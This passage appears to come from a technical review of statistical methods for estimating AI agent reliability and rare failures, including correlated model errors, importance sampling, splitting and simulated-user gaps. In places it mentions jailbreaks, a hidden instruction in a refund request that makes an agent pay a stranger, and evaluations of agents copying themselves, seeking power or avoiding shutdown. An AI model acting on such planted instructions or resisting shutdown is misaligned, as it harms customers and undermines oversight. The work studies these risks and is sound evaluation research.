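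Studies that test language models on questions with known answers have found similar dependence between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

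These dependent errors can also distort the measured pass rate when a model is the grader. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and scored other models against it. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because wrong answers they shared with it were marked correct. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models, because their correct answers were marked wrong where the grader was mistaken. If an agent and its grader misunderstand a policy in the same way, the agent's pass rate will be too high, and more runs will not correct it.

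Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by estimating how strongly each question drew other models to the same wrong answer. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, asking each question five times. They also measured how similar the models were by compressing their answers to unrelated open-ended questions, since similar texts compress better together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible agreement, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar.

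Choosing models that write differently might therefore reduce shared errors, although Tieman and Markou did not test whether this improves voting. Their correction is useful for choosing between models, but it removes a kind of dependence that matters in a vote. If a badly worded question misleads every model, the majority is wrong even if the models otherwise differ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effect on voting directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula used above for repeated runs, nine models with this correlation are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent models. Even an unlimited number would be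 equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine models was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli also ran a Monte Carlo simulation in which the models kept their own error rates at each level of difficulty but erred independently. In that simulation, the majority vote was correct about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

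This test may exaggerate how often models are wrong together. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority views. But voting also failed to beat the best model on two other sets of items, including one with a majority accuracy of 89%.

Legal questions produced a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote did not always select it. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

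A model's confidence may not help detect errors it shares with other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each usually repeated that answer when asked again. The sample was too small to show that the models shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

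### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Assuming that failures are independent can make a risk look too small or too large, depending on which combination of failures causes harm. The table shows this for three components that each fail 10% of the time.

| What causes the system to fail | Independent failures | Failures always coincide | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one component fails | 27.1% | 10% | 10% to 30% |
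| At least two fail | 2.8% | 10% | 0% to 15% |
| All three fail | 0.1% | 10% | 0% to 10% |

Shared failures lower the risk of system failure when every component has to work, because the failures overlap, but raise it when one working component is enough. With a majority vote among three components that each fail 10% of the time, the worst case is that exactly two fail whenever any does. The majority is then wrong 15% of the time, compared with 10% if all three always fail together, because the same number of failures produces more wrong majorities.

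The ranges follow from two rules. If events A and B have probabilities a and b, the probability of both cannot exceed the smaller of a and b, and the probability of at least one cannot exceed a + b. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies these rules to an agent that removes sensitive details from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends it to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the second is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. Sensitive data leaks if the first file is sensitive and the tool fails, or if the second file is sensitive.

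If the events are independent, the first route has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Adding the second route and subtracting the overlap gives a risk of 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272, or 27.2%. If the dependence is unknown, the first route's probability could be as high as 0.1, because the tool might fail only on sensitive files. The two routes might also never overlap, which gives a maximum risk of 0.1 + 0.2, or 30%. The risk could be as low as 20% if the tool failed only when the first file had nothing to remove.

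The difference can be much larger when an agent repeats the same safeguard. If a removal tool fails 10% of the time and the agent runs it twice, assuming independence gives a 1% chance (0.1²) that both runs fail. But a tool that misses a particular kind of detail the first time will probably miss it again, so the risk may still be 10%.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested how often assuming independence leads to a wrong decision. They used recorded commands and tool calls from two agent benchmarks, Intercode and ATBench, excluding runs too complex for an exact calculation. The Intercode runs did not send data to anyone, so they added a final step that did. They generated random ranges for the probabilities that files were sensitive and that tools failed, then calculated the highest leak risk possible under any dependence among these events. They compared this maximum with a Monte Carlo estimate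 from 10,000 draws that treated the inputs as independent.

The table shows the share of cases above each risk threshold that the Monte Carlo estimate put below it.

| Risk threshold | ATBench, missed | Intercode, missed | Intercode, missed with highest input probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 40% | 4% |
| 50% | 8% | 30% | 17% |
| 80% | 21% | 36% | 6% |

The first two columns of results overstate the effect of independence. The Monte Carlo estimate drew each input probability at random from its range, while the worst case could use the top of the range. With the highest values in both calculations, the estimate missed far fewer Intercode cases (last column). Most of the original gap on Intercode therefore came from the choice of input probabilities.

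The misses are also measured against a worst case computed from randomly generated inputs and are not observed leaks. Real failures may be less dependent than the worst case allows.

In another version of the Intercode test, the researchers specified that sensitive files tended to occur in the same runs and that tool failures were independent. The Monte Carlo estimate then overestimated the risk instead of underestimating it. Of the cases it put above the 20% threshold, 39% belonged below it. One sensitive file is enough to cause a leak, so the risk is lower when sensitive files are concentrated in a few runs than when they are spread across many.

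Worst-case bounds become less useful as runs get longer. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of causing a leak, the risk for the whole run is 63% if the steps fail independently, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. To narrow the range, the tester needs evidence about which failures occur together.

A tester can run an agent and its checker on the same requests and count how often both fail. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also examines the faults manually, because failures that look different may have the same cause. Measuring joint failures directly can require many more tests than assuming independence. If neither the agent nor the checker made an error in about 100 requests, that would support a 3% upper bound on each one's error rate, and multiplying the two bounds suggests that both fail on fewer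 than 0.09% of requests. Without assuming independence, it would take about 3,300 requests with no joint failure to support that figure.

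## Estimating rare failures

The 3,300 requests in the last example would support a claim that failures occur less than once in a thousand requests. The worst failures need a much lower limit. If the refund shop handles a million requests a month and its agent pays the wrong person once in 100,000 requests, it makes ten wrong payments a month on average. Observing such rare failures in a test takes many runs, so testers have looked for ways to learn about them from fewer.

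### The cost of plain simulation

For a small failure rate p and N independent runs, the relative standard error (the standard error divided by p) is close to 1/√(pN). Since pN is the expected number of failures, precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, which means about 10 million runs if the agent fails once in 100,000. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule that estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² samples.

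| Failure rate | Runs without a failure for a 95% upper bound at this rate | Runs to estimate this rate with 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

The middle column, which comes from the rule of three, requires far fewer trials, but an agent has a good chance of passing such a test only if it is far more reliable than the claim requires.

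At 10 cents a run, 10 million runs would cost a million dollars and produce one figure for one version of the agent.

### High reliability and the limits of testing

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s, when the target for flight-critical systems was a failure probability of at most one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, testing alone could support that figure only after 3 billion such flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of flying.

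Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no statistical method available to them avoided the need for this much testing. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate the decline in failure rate as programmers fix faults, also needed too much testing. So did N-version programming. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in 10 billion runs. Ruling out a higher joint rate would take about 30 billion runs, which would be enough to establish the pair's reliability without assuming independence.

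*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that the reliability required of the most critical software is often higher than anyone can demonstrate, even when the software may achieve it. Suppose a Bayesian tester starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n runs without a failure, the probability that the next n runs are also free of failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A clean test of 3,000 runs therefore gives only about a one in two chance that the next 3,000 will be clean. A tester with other evidence, such as a mathematical proof about part of the code, could start from a more favourable prior, but the reliability claim would then depend mainly on that evidence.

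The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, using the American rate at the time of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher would take about 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence would take about 96 deaths, which at the American rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Across the cases considered, the distance ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. The paper concludes that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

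A tester can run thousands of software agents in parallel without endangering anyone, so failure rates that would take centuries to measure on a road may be measurable in simulation with enough money. The result would still describe the simulated environment, and measuring a rate of one in a billion by plain sampling remains impractical. Methods that concentrate the runs on failures can reduce the number needed, sometimes enormously.

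### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the test, then gives each one less weight in the estimate. If p(y) is the probability of run y under ordinary conditions and q(y) is its probability under the altered conditions, the estimated failure rate is:

(1/N) × Σ f(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

The sum covers the N test runs, and f(yᵢ) is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. A run appears in the test with probability q and has weight p/q, so on average it contributes p, as it would in an ordinary test.

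Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong person only after the payment tool times out. Timeouts occur in one run out of 1,000, and 1% of them lead to a wrong payment, which gives the rate of one in 100,000. The tester makes the tool time out in half of the test runs, so each run with a timeout has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 20,000 runs, the tester expects 10,000 timeouts and 100 wrong payments, for an estimate of 100 × 0.002/20,000, or one in 100,000. The relative standard error is about 10%, the same as from 10 million ordinary runs.

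The weight depends on how often timeouts ordinarily occur. If they really occur in one run out of 500, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and more test runs will not reveal the mistake.

A worse error occurs when the agent has another way to fail. Suppose it also confuses customers with the same name when there is no timeout, and this causes one more wrong payment in every 100,000 ordinary runs, raising the true rate to two in 100,000. Half of the test runs have no timeout, so the tester would expect only 0.1 failures of the new kind in 20,000 runs. About 90% of such tests would contain none, and their estimates would be half the true rate, with an apparent relative error of only 10%. Most of the remaining tests would contain one such failure, with a weight of about 2, and the estimate would be about 11 in 100,000. The method is correct on average, but almost every individual estimate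 is badly wrong.

If the tester forced a timeout in every run, the second kind of failure could never appear, and the estimate would be too low on average. The formula is unbiased only if every failure possible under ordinary conditions is also possible in the test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) therefore mixes a sampling distribution learned from failures with the original distribution. If a tenth of the runs come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10. This limits how much an overlooked type of failure can distort the estimate, but does not make that type much easier to find.

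A language model can also, on rare occasions, fail because of its own random choice of words, even when nothing unusual happens in the environment. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often such failures occur. They train a copy of the model to raise a score related to the failure, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. They then sample from the copy and weight each output by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and the copy.

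That ratio is the product of one factor per token. If the altered model gives each token in a 1,000-token output a probability 1% lower than the original does, the output's weight is about 23,000. Small differences can thus produce huge weights in a long agent run. Yang and colleagues also warn that the observed weights can look stable when the sample contains few or no outputs from an important route to failure because the altered model rarely follows it.

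They tested the method on two small models, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, using events whose probabilities they could establish separately. Most events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token texts, the method needed about 1,100 samples on the smaller model for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. It used about 950 times less computing time, including the time to train the altered model.

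The efficiency gains were smaller when the event had several parts. For texts that had to contain three given words in any order, the largest gain was about 11-fold, and plain sampling was more efficient for four of the five events tested. An agent's failure may require many actions in any of several orders, so these events are probably a better guide to agents than the single-token ones.

### Splitting a failure into stages

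Splitting does not require the tester to change how the agent behaves. The tester divides the route to a failure into stages and estimates the probability of reaching each stage from the one before:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(failure | last stage)

The vertical bar means "given that the run has reached", so the formula does not assume that the stages are independent.

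Suppose a failure has five stages, counting the failure itself as the fifth, and the agent reaches each from the previous one with probability 0.1. The overall probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With n runs at a stage, the relative variance of that stage's estimate is 0.9/(0.1n), or 9/n. If the estimates are independent, their relative variances approximately add, so the relative variance of their product is about 45/n. A relative error of 10% corresponds to a relative variance of 0.01, so the tester needs about 4,500 runs at each stage, or 22,500 in total. Each run covers only one stage, so it is shorter than a complete run.

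The tester starts 4,500 runs from the beginning and saves the state of the roughly 450 that reach the first stage. The saved state includes the agent's message history and the shop's database. The tester then starts ten new runs from each saved state, keeps those that reach the second stage, and continues in the same way. Runs from the same state diverge because the model chooses its words partly at random.

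The figure of 22,500 is optimistic because runs that start from the same saved state tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose that, at every stage after the first, half of the saved states have a 19% chance of reaching the next stage and the other half have a 1% chance. The average is still 10%, but the relative error of the final estimate rises from 10% to about 13%. The tester can reduce this error by saving more states and running each one fewer times. If only a handful of runs reach a stage, every later result depends on those few runs.

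### What can serve as a stage

For a wrong payment caused by confusing two customers, the stages might be finding two customers with the same name, opening the wrong record, failing to check the address, preparing the payment and sending it. Each stage should be visible in the trace, and every failure of interest should pass through it. The tester must also be able to restore the situation exactly, which is easy with a practice database but may be impossible with a live website or a real customer.

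Engineers usually measure progress towards a failure with a score, such as the load on a bridge. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) uses splitting for a different statistical problem and describes an adaptive version that sets each new level from the scores the current samples have reached. The user does not have to choose the levels in advance but still needs a score.

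Many agent failures have no obvious score for how close a run is to failing. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. A tester can tell afterwards whether the agent did this, but there may be no earlier sign that it was getting closer. The ideal score would be the probability that the run eventually fails, given everything that has happened so far. At the start of the run, that probability is the failure rate the tester is trying to estimate, so anyone who could calculate the score exactly would already have the answer.

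Researchers have therefore tried to get an approximate score from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that designing a score by hand requires detailed knowledge of how failures arise, so it learns one from the activations of a safety classifier and applies it to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applied adaptive splitting to the activations of very small models with one to four layers. The best estimator depended on how heavily overestimates were penalized relative to underestimates. For a catastrophic failure, a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable to one with a smaller average error.

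*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that does not require every failure to pass through fixed stages. The method generates many partial responses together and pauses at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then gives more copies to promising groups and fewer to common, harmless ones. Each copy carries a share of its group's total weight.

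For example, 100 partial responses might start with a weight of 0.01 each. At the first pause, 5 look promising and 95 do not. The program draws 50 copies from each group. Each promising copy has a weight of 0.05/50, or 0.001, and each of the others has a weight of 0.95/50, or 0.019. The estimated probability of the event is the total weight of the completed responses in which it occurred.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped, although poor grouping makes it less precise. As in importance sampling, a single estimate can still be too low, because a rare route to failure with few copies will usually produce no failures. In their experiments on generated text, such as toxic stories, the method was more efficient than plain sampling. For an agent, a natural place to pause would be after each tool call. Grouping by activations requires access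 to the model's internals.

### Milestones and expert help

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two step-by-step methods for estimating how likely an agent is to complete a dangerous task, such as setting up a copy of itself on another computer. The rare event in that work is the agent's success. The milestone method divides the task into steps, starts the agent at each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. In the expert best-of-N method, a person chooses among several next actions at each step, and the calculation lowers the estimated success rate according to how much the person helped.

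*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) analyses the milestone method and expert best-of-N as Monte Carlo estimators. The milestone method is a form of splitting, and expert best-of-N is a form of importance sampling. Both methods gave estimates that varied less than those from plain sampling but underestimated how often agents succeeded.

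One test of the milestone method used ten multi-step tasks, most of them from GAIA, with GPT-3.5-turbo on the easier tasks and GPT-4o on the rest. It compared 100 complete runs of each task with 100 runs per milestone. When a complete run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the method worked well, and only one task's observed success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval. When any run with a correct final answer counted as a success, seven of the ten fell outside, and the estimates were consistently too low.

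The milestone method counts only successes that follow the planned route. If an agent completes a task by that route 1% of the time and by some other route 3% of the time, the milestone estimate will settle near 1% instead of 4%, no matter how many runs the tester adds. The tasks in this experiment were chosen because each step depended on the last, so the error could be larger on work such as debugging, where an agent can often fix problems in any order.

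Expert best-of-N has a different fault, which is that it can greatly underestimate the success rate. The expert looks through the possible actions in order of their probability under the model and picks the first that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the i-th action, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so the factor is one half even when the expert accepts the model's first choice. On a ten-step task where almost any action would work, the estimate could not exceed (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, although the agent would nearly always succeed. The correct factor is the importance weight p/q, which would be close to 1 at each of these steps. In the experiments, the estimates had little relation to the true success rates.

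These errors are dangerous because a developer could conclude that an agent cannot do something harmful when it sometimes can. Højmark and colleagues suggested trying weighted ensemble sampling instead, a method that Liu and colleagues later adapted to language models.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), another follow-up, returns to multi-step agents and covers what a developer can conclude when every milestone test fails. Phuong and colleagues had tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a four-milestone task, with ten unaided runs at each milestone, and all 40 runs failed. They reported an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a single complete attempt would succeed. A deployed agent might make many attempts, so Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues calculated how many the same 40 failures could cover.

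The record supports, with 97.5% confidence, a chance of at most 1% that the agent completes the task within a limited number of attempts, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt. That limit depends on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is at least 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10.

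The record is consistent with a success rate of up to about 8.8% at each milestone, because 40 runs at that rate would all fail 2.5% of the time. An agent that restarts after each failure needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%, from any starting point. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and has more than a 1% chance of getting them by the eleventh attempt. To put an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the chance of completing a four-milestone task over a million attempts, a developer needs about 1,200 failed milestone tests if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none.

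Both calculations assume that the agent's chance of success in deployment never exceeds its chance from the prepared starting points, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the milestone tests do not check this assumption. It fails if the agent finds another route, learns from earlier attempts or benefits from something that helps with several steps. Suppose that the agent has access to a document that makes every step succeed in 8.8% of deployments, and that it never succeeds in the rest. Single tests in fresh deployments would show an 8.8% success rate at each milestone. The agent would complete the whole task in four attempts in 8.8% of deployments, about 1,500 times as often as the independent calculation predicts.

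### Extrapolating to deployment scale

Some inputs are much more likely than others to make a model misbehave, and a deployment will include riskier inputs than a small test does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the riskiest inputs in a test to forecast how risky the worst inputs will be in a deployment up to a thousand times larger.

An input's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be well above zero even if one trial of the input did not produce the behaviour. The method converts each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumes that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, a standard statistical model for extreme values. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. The method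 fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to rarer inputs.

For example, suppose the riskiest input in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. If the straight line holds, the exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of inputs. The riskiest input in 10,000 would then have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 30,000, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 2,400. The tester can also forecast the chance of at least one failure, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all the inputs, where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of input i.

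In one set of tests, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed efficiently from a model's token probabilities. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the inputs. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the rest were presumably off by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

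Another set of tests used multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The inputs were 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before users give theirs. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, and 0.19 on questions where no prompt in the small test had made the model favour the harmful answer. The probabilities of the harmful answers were much larger than those of the harmful sentences, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues also caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

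The forecasts assume that the test and the deployment draw inputs from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores lie on the line that describes the extreme tail. A separate kind of input can make the second assumption false even when the first is true. Suppose one refund request in 100,000 contains a hidden instruction that always makes the agent pay a stranger. A test of 1,000 requests would have a 99% chance of including no such request, and the other requests would produce the same line whether or not the hidden instructions existed.

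Applying the method to agents would also take a lot of computation. An agent can reach the same failure through many sequences of actions, so the probability of one sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of the failure. In a smaller experiment on whether responses contained useful instructions, Jones and colleagues had to sample 100 responses to each request, and 500 for some substances. The same sampling for 1,000 agent tasks would take 100,000 to 500,000 complete runs. They suggest reducing the number of runs by stopping early on inputs that are unlikely to be among the riskiest, since only the ten highest scores affect the line.

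## Whether simulated tasks, users and tools match real use

Forecasting from a test to a larger deployment assumes that both draw inputs from the same distribution. Using a pass rate from a simulated environment to predict real performance also requires the simulation to be realistic and the grading to be accurate. Tasks must occur in their real proportions, simulated users must treat the agent as customers would, tools must fail as real ones do, and the grader must distinguish good runs from bad. Any of these conditions can fail even if the others hold, and more runs won't correct the problem. The agent may also behave differently when it judges that a situation is a test.

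### The mix of tasks

If half of a shop's real requests involve two orders, reweighting the refund agent's existing results lowers its estimated pass rate from 0.90 to 0.75. The estimate is 1 − 0.5h, where h is the share of two-order requests, so an error of 10 percentage points in h changes it by 5 percentage points.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The 20 two-order tasks had 160 runs in total, so if they are all equally hard, their pass rate has a standard error of √(0.25/160), or 0.040. This contributes 0.2 × 0.040, or 0.008, to the error of the original average and 0.020 to the error of the reweighted one. A tester who had known the real mix and chosen 50 tasks of each kind would have reduced this contribution to 0.013 with the same 800 runs.

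*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the mix of tasks can affect an agent's success rate. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user, the agent succeeded on about 68% of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. The paper's study with human participants used 18 of these tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels between 0% and 100% success. Because of this selection, the same agent averages 50% on the 18 tasks with the simulated user. Anyone who compared the study's human results with the 68% would wrongly attribute the effect of the different tasks to the change of users.

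Reweighting can't correct for a kind of task that the test left out. Suppose 5% of real requests involve gift cards, which the test never covered, and the agent passes 75% of the rest. Its overall pass rate could be anywhere from 71% to 76%. That range may be narrow enough for choosing between two agents, but no amount of testing on other requests could show that an agent's failure rate is below 5%, because it might fail every gift card request.

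A tester can look for missing kinds of task by drawing real requests at random and checking whether the test covers each one. If it covers all of 300 requests, the rule of three puts the uncovered share below 1% with 95% confidence. This check depends on sensible categories. If real two-order requests are messier than the 20 in the test, the reliability estimate will be too high even though the categories match.

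### Simulated users

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated user with 451 people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The participants read the task instructions and played the customer in conversations with the agent, GPT-5.2. Each of the 165 retail and airline tasks had three of these conversations. The researchers also tried 31 language models as the customer, with the same agent and tasks.

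The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its highest success rate was 77.8%. This 14-point gap is the most extreme of many results, so the typical gap is smaller, but it is too large to be explained by the sampling error of about two points in the human figure.

The simulated users were easier to serve than real people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulated users often gave a full name, email address and order number at once, where a person might only ask for help with a return. Those conversations didn't test whether the agent would ask for missing details. Simulated users were also less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong.

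Agents succeeded less often with each of four models trained specifically to imitate people as the simulated user than with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions. A simulated user that makes the agent fail more often is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

They also measured how closely the simulated and human success rates matched at each of five levels of task difficulty. They averaged the absolute differences between the two rates, weighting each level by its number of tasks, so errors in opposite directions at different levels can't cancel. The average difference ranged from 0.096 to 0.220 for the models in their main results. Separate groups of human participants differed from one another by 0.081, probably in large part by chance, so the best simulated user came about as close to people as the groups did to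 each other.

That user was GPT-4o, whose communication style was among the least human. A simulated user that communicates more like a human therefore does not necessarily produce more realistic outcomes. Using 483 of these human conversations, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) also found, in *CUEing User Simulators*, that ranking simulation methods by how human they seemed gave a different order from ranking them by how well they reproduced the agent's successes and failures. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to make it act more like the participants, some of its habits became more human, but the mismatch in outcomes grew from 0.18 to 0.29 on 50 tasks.

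Training a model to act as a user may work better than instructing it to. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a mismatch of 0.069 for a small trained model, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5. If these figures are comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, 0.069 is below the difference between groups of people, and the measure can't show much further improvement.

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for their 18 tasks. The agent succeeded with American participants 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average of 50%, but large errors in opposite directions offset each other in that average. The agent succeeded with 31% of American participants on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with only 39% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

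Some of the apparent underestimate on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will fail it five times in a row 17% of the time, so on a group of tasks selected for five failures, the agent will usually do better when tested again. This effect can't easily explain the result at 60%, because success rates on tasks selected at that level should on average stay near it or move slightly towards the overall rate of 68%, and the human result was much lower. Still, there were only three tasks at each level.

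How closely simulation matched real people also varied between groups. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English, with a mismatch of 11.7 points between simulation and real use. Among those who spoke African American Vernacular English, it succeeded with 39.4%, and the mismatch was 20.3 points. If a shop's customers differ from the usual test participants, the agent's success rate there could be further from the simulated rate than the overall comparison suggests.

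The people in both studies were only playing the part of customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user for 62% and 40% of the failures respectively. A participant who forgets part of the instructions can cause a failure that wouldn't happen with a customer who knows what they want. But a real customer may be angrier than a paid participant or explain the problem less clearly. The success rates with people are better evidence about real use than those with simulated users, but they don't measure it.

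A tester can measure how much the choice of simulated user affects an agent's score without recruiting human participants. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks, with seven models in turn as the simulated user. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. About half of that range was due to one user model, GPT-5.4-mini, without which the lowest score was 0.720.

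They also checked whether each simulated user had followed its own instructions, using 2,141 criteria that a language model wrote and applied. In 24.4% of the agent's successful runs, the simulated user had failed at least one criterion. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. This changed the pass rate by only about 4 points on average, but it made the task easier than its designers had intended, since the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful runs with this fault.

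In a less common but more serious fault, the simulated user abandoned or changed its goal. The agent's pass rate was 52 points lower in these runs. Counting them as the agent's failures will underestimate its reliability, but discarding every run with a faulty user could overestimate it by removing the difficult conversations. It is safer to fix the simulated user and repeat the affected tasks.

Some tests deliberately vary the simulated user's personality. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses personalities such as confrontational and easily distracted, and reports a pass rate of 50% with some and 100% with others on the same task. The experiment had only 19 runs across five tasks, so a single failure could account for this difference. It shows how to search for personalities that cause failures, but it can't measure how common they are among real users.

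### Tools that fail

In most simulated environments, the tools work every time. Real tools time out, reject requests that come too quickly, return incomplete answers or change their data format. To find out how an agent handles these failures, testers use fault injection, in which software between the agent and its tools occasionally replaces a correct response with a faulty one.

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, applied this to 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The software chose at random whether to inject a fault into each tool call, and at the main experiment's setting it did so for about 17.5% of calls. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which also has the model reflect on its failures. Each design attempted each task twice under every combination of conditions.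 Some runs also had reworded requests, with synonyms, irrelevant details or corrections partway through.

Rewording reduced Gemini's pass rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. The separate effects of each kind of fault were small:

| Fault injected | Runs passed, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
| Partial responses only | 78 |
| Mixture of faults | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits, which refuse a call because the agent has made too many, do the most damage, but the difference from the mixture is only two runs, well within chance. ReAct also recovered from faults more often than Reflexion (38 of 47 faults compared with 35 of 52), but that difference is well within chance too. When Gupta combined faults with reworded requests, Gemini's rate fell to about 84%, so faults may matter more when the request is also hard to interpret, an effect that a tester would miss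 by varying one condition at a time.

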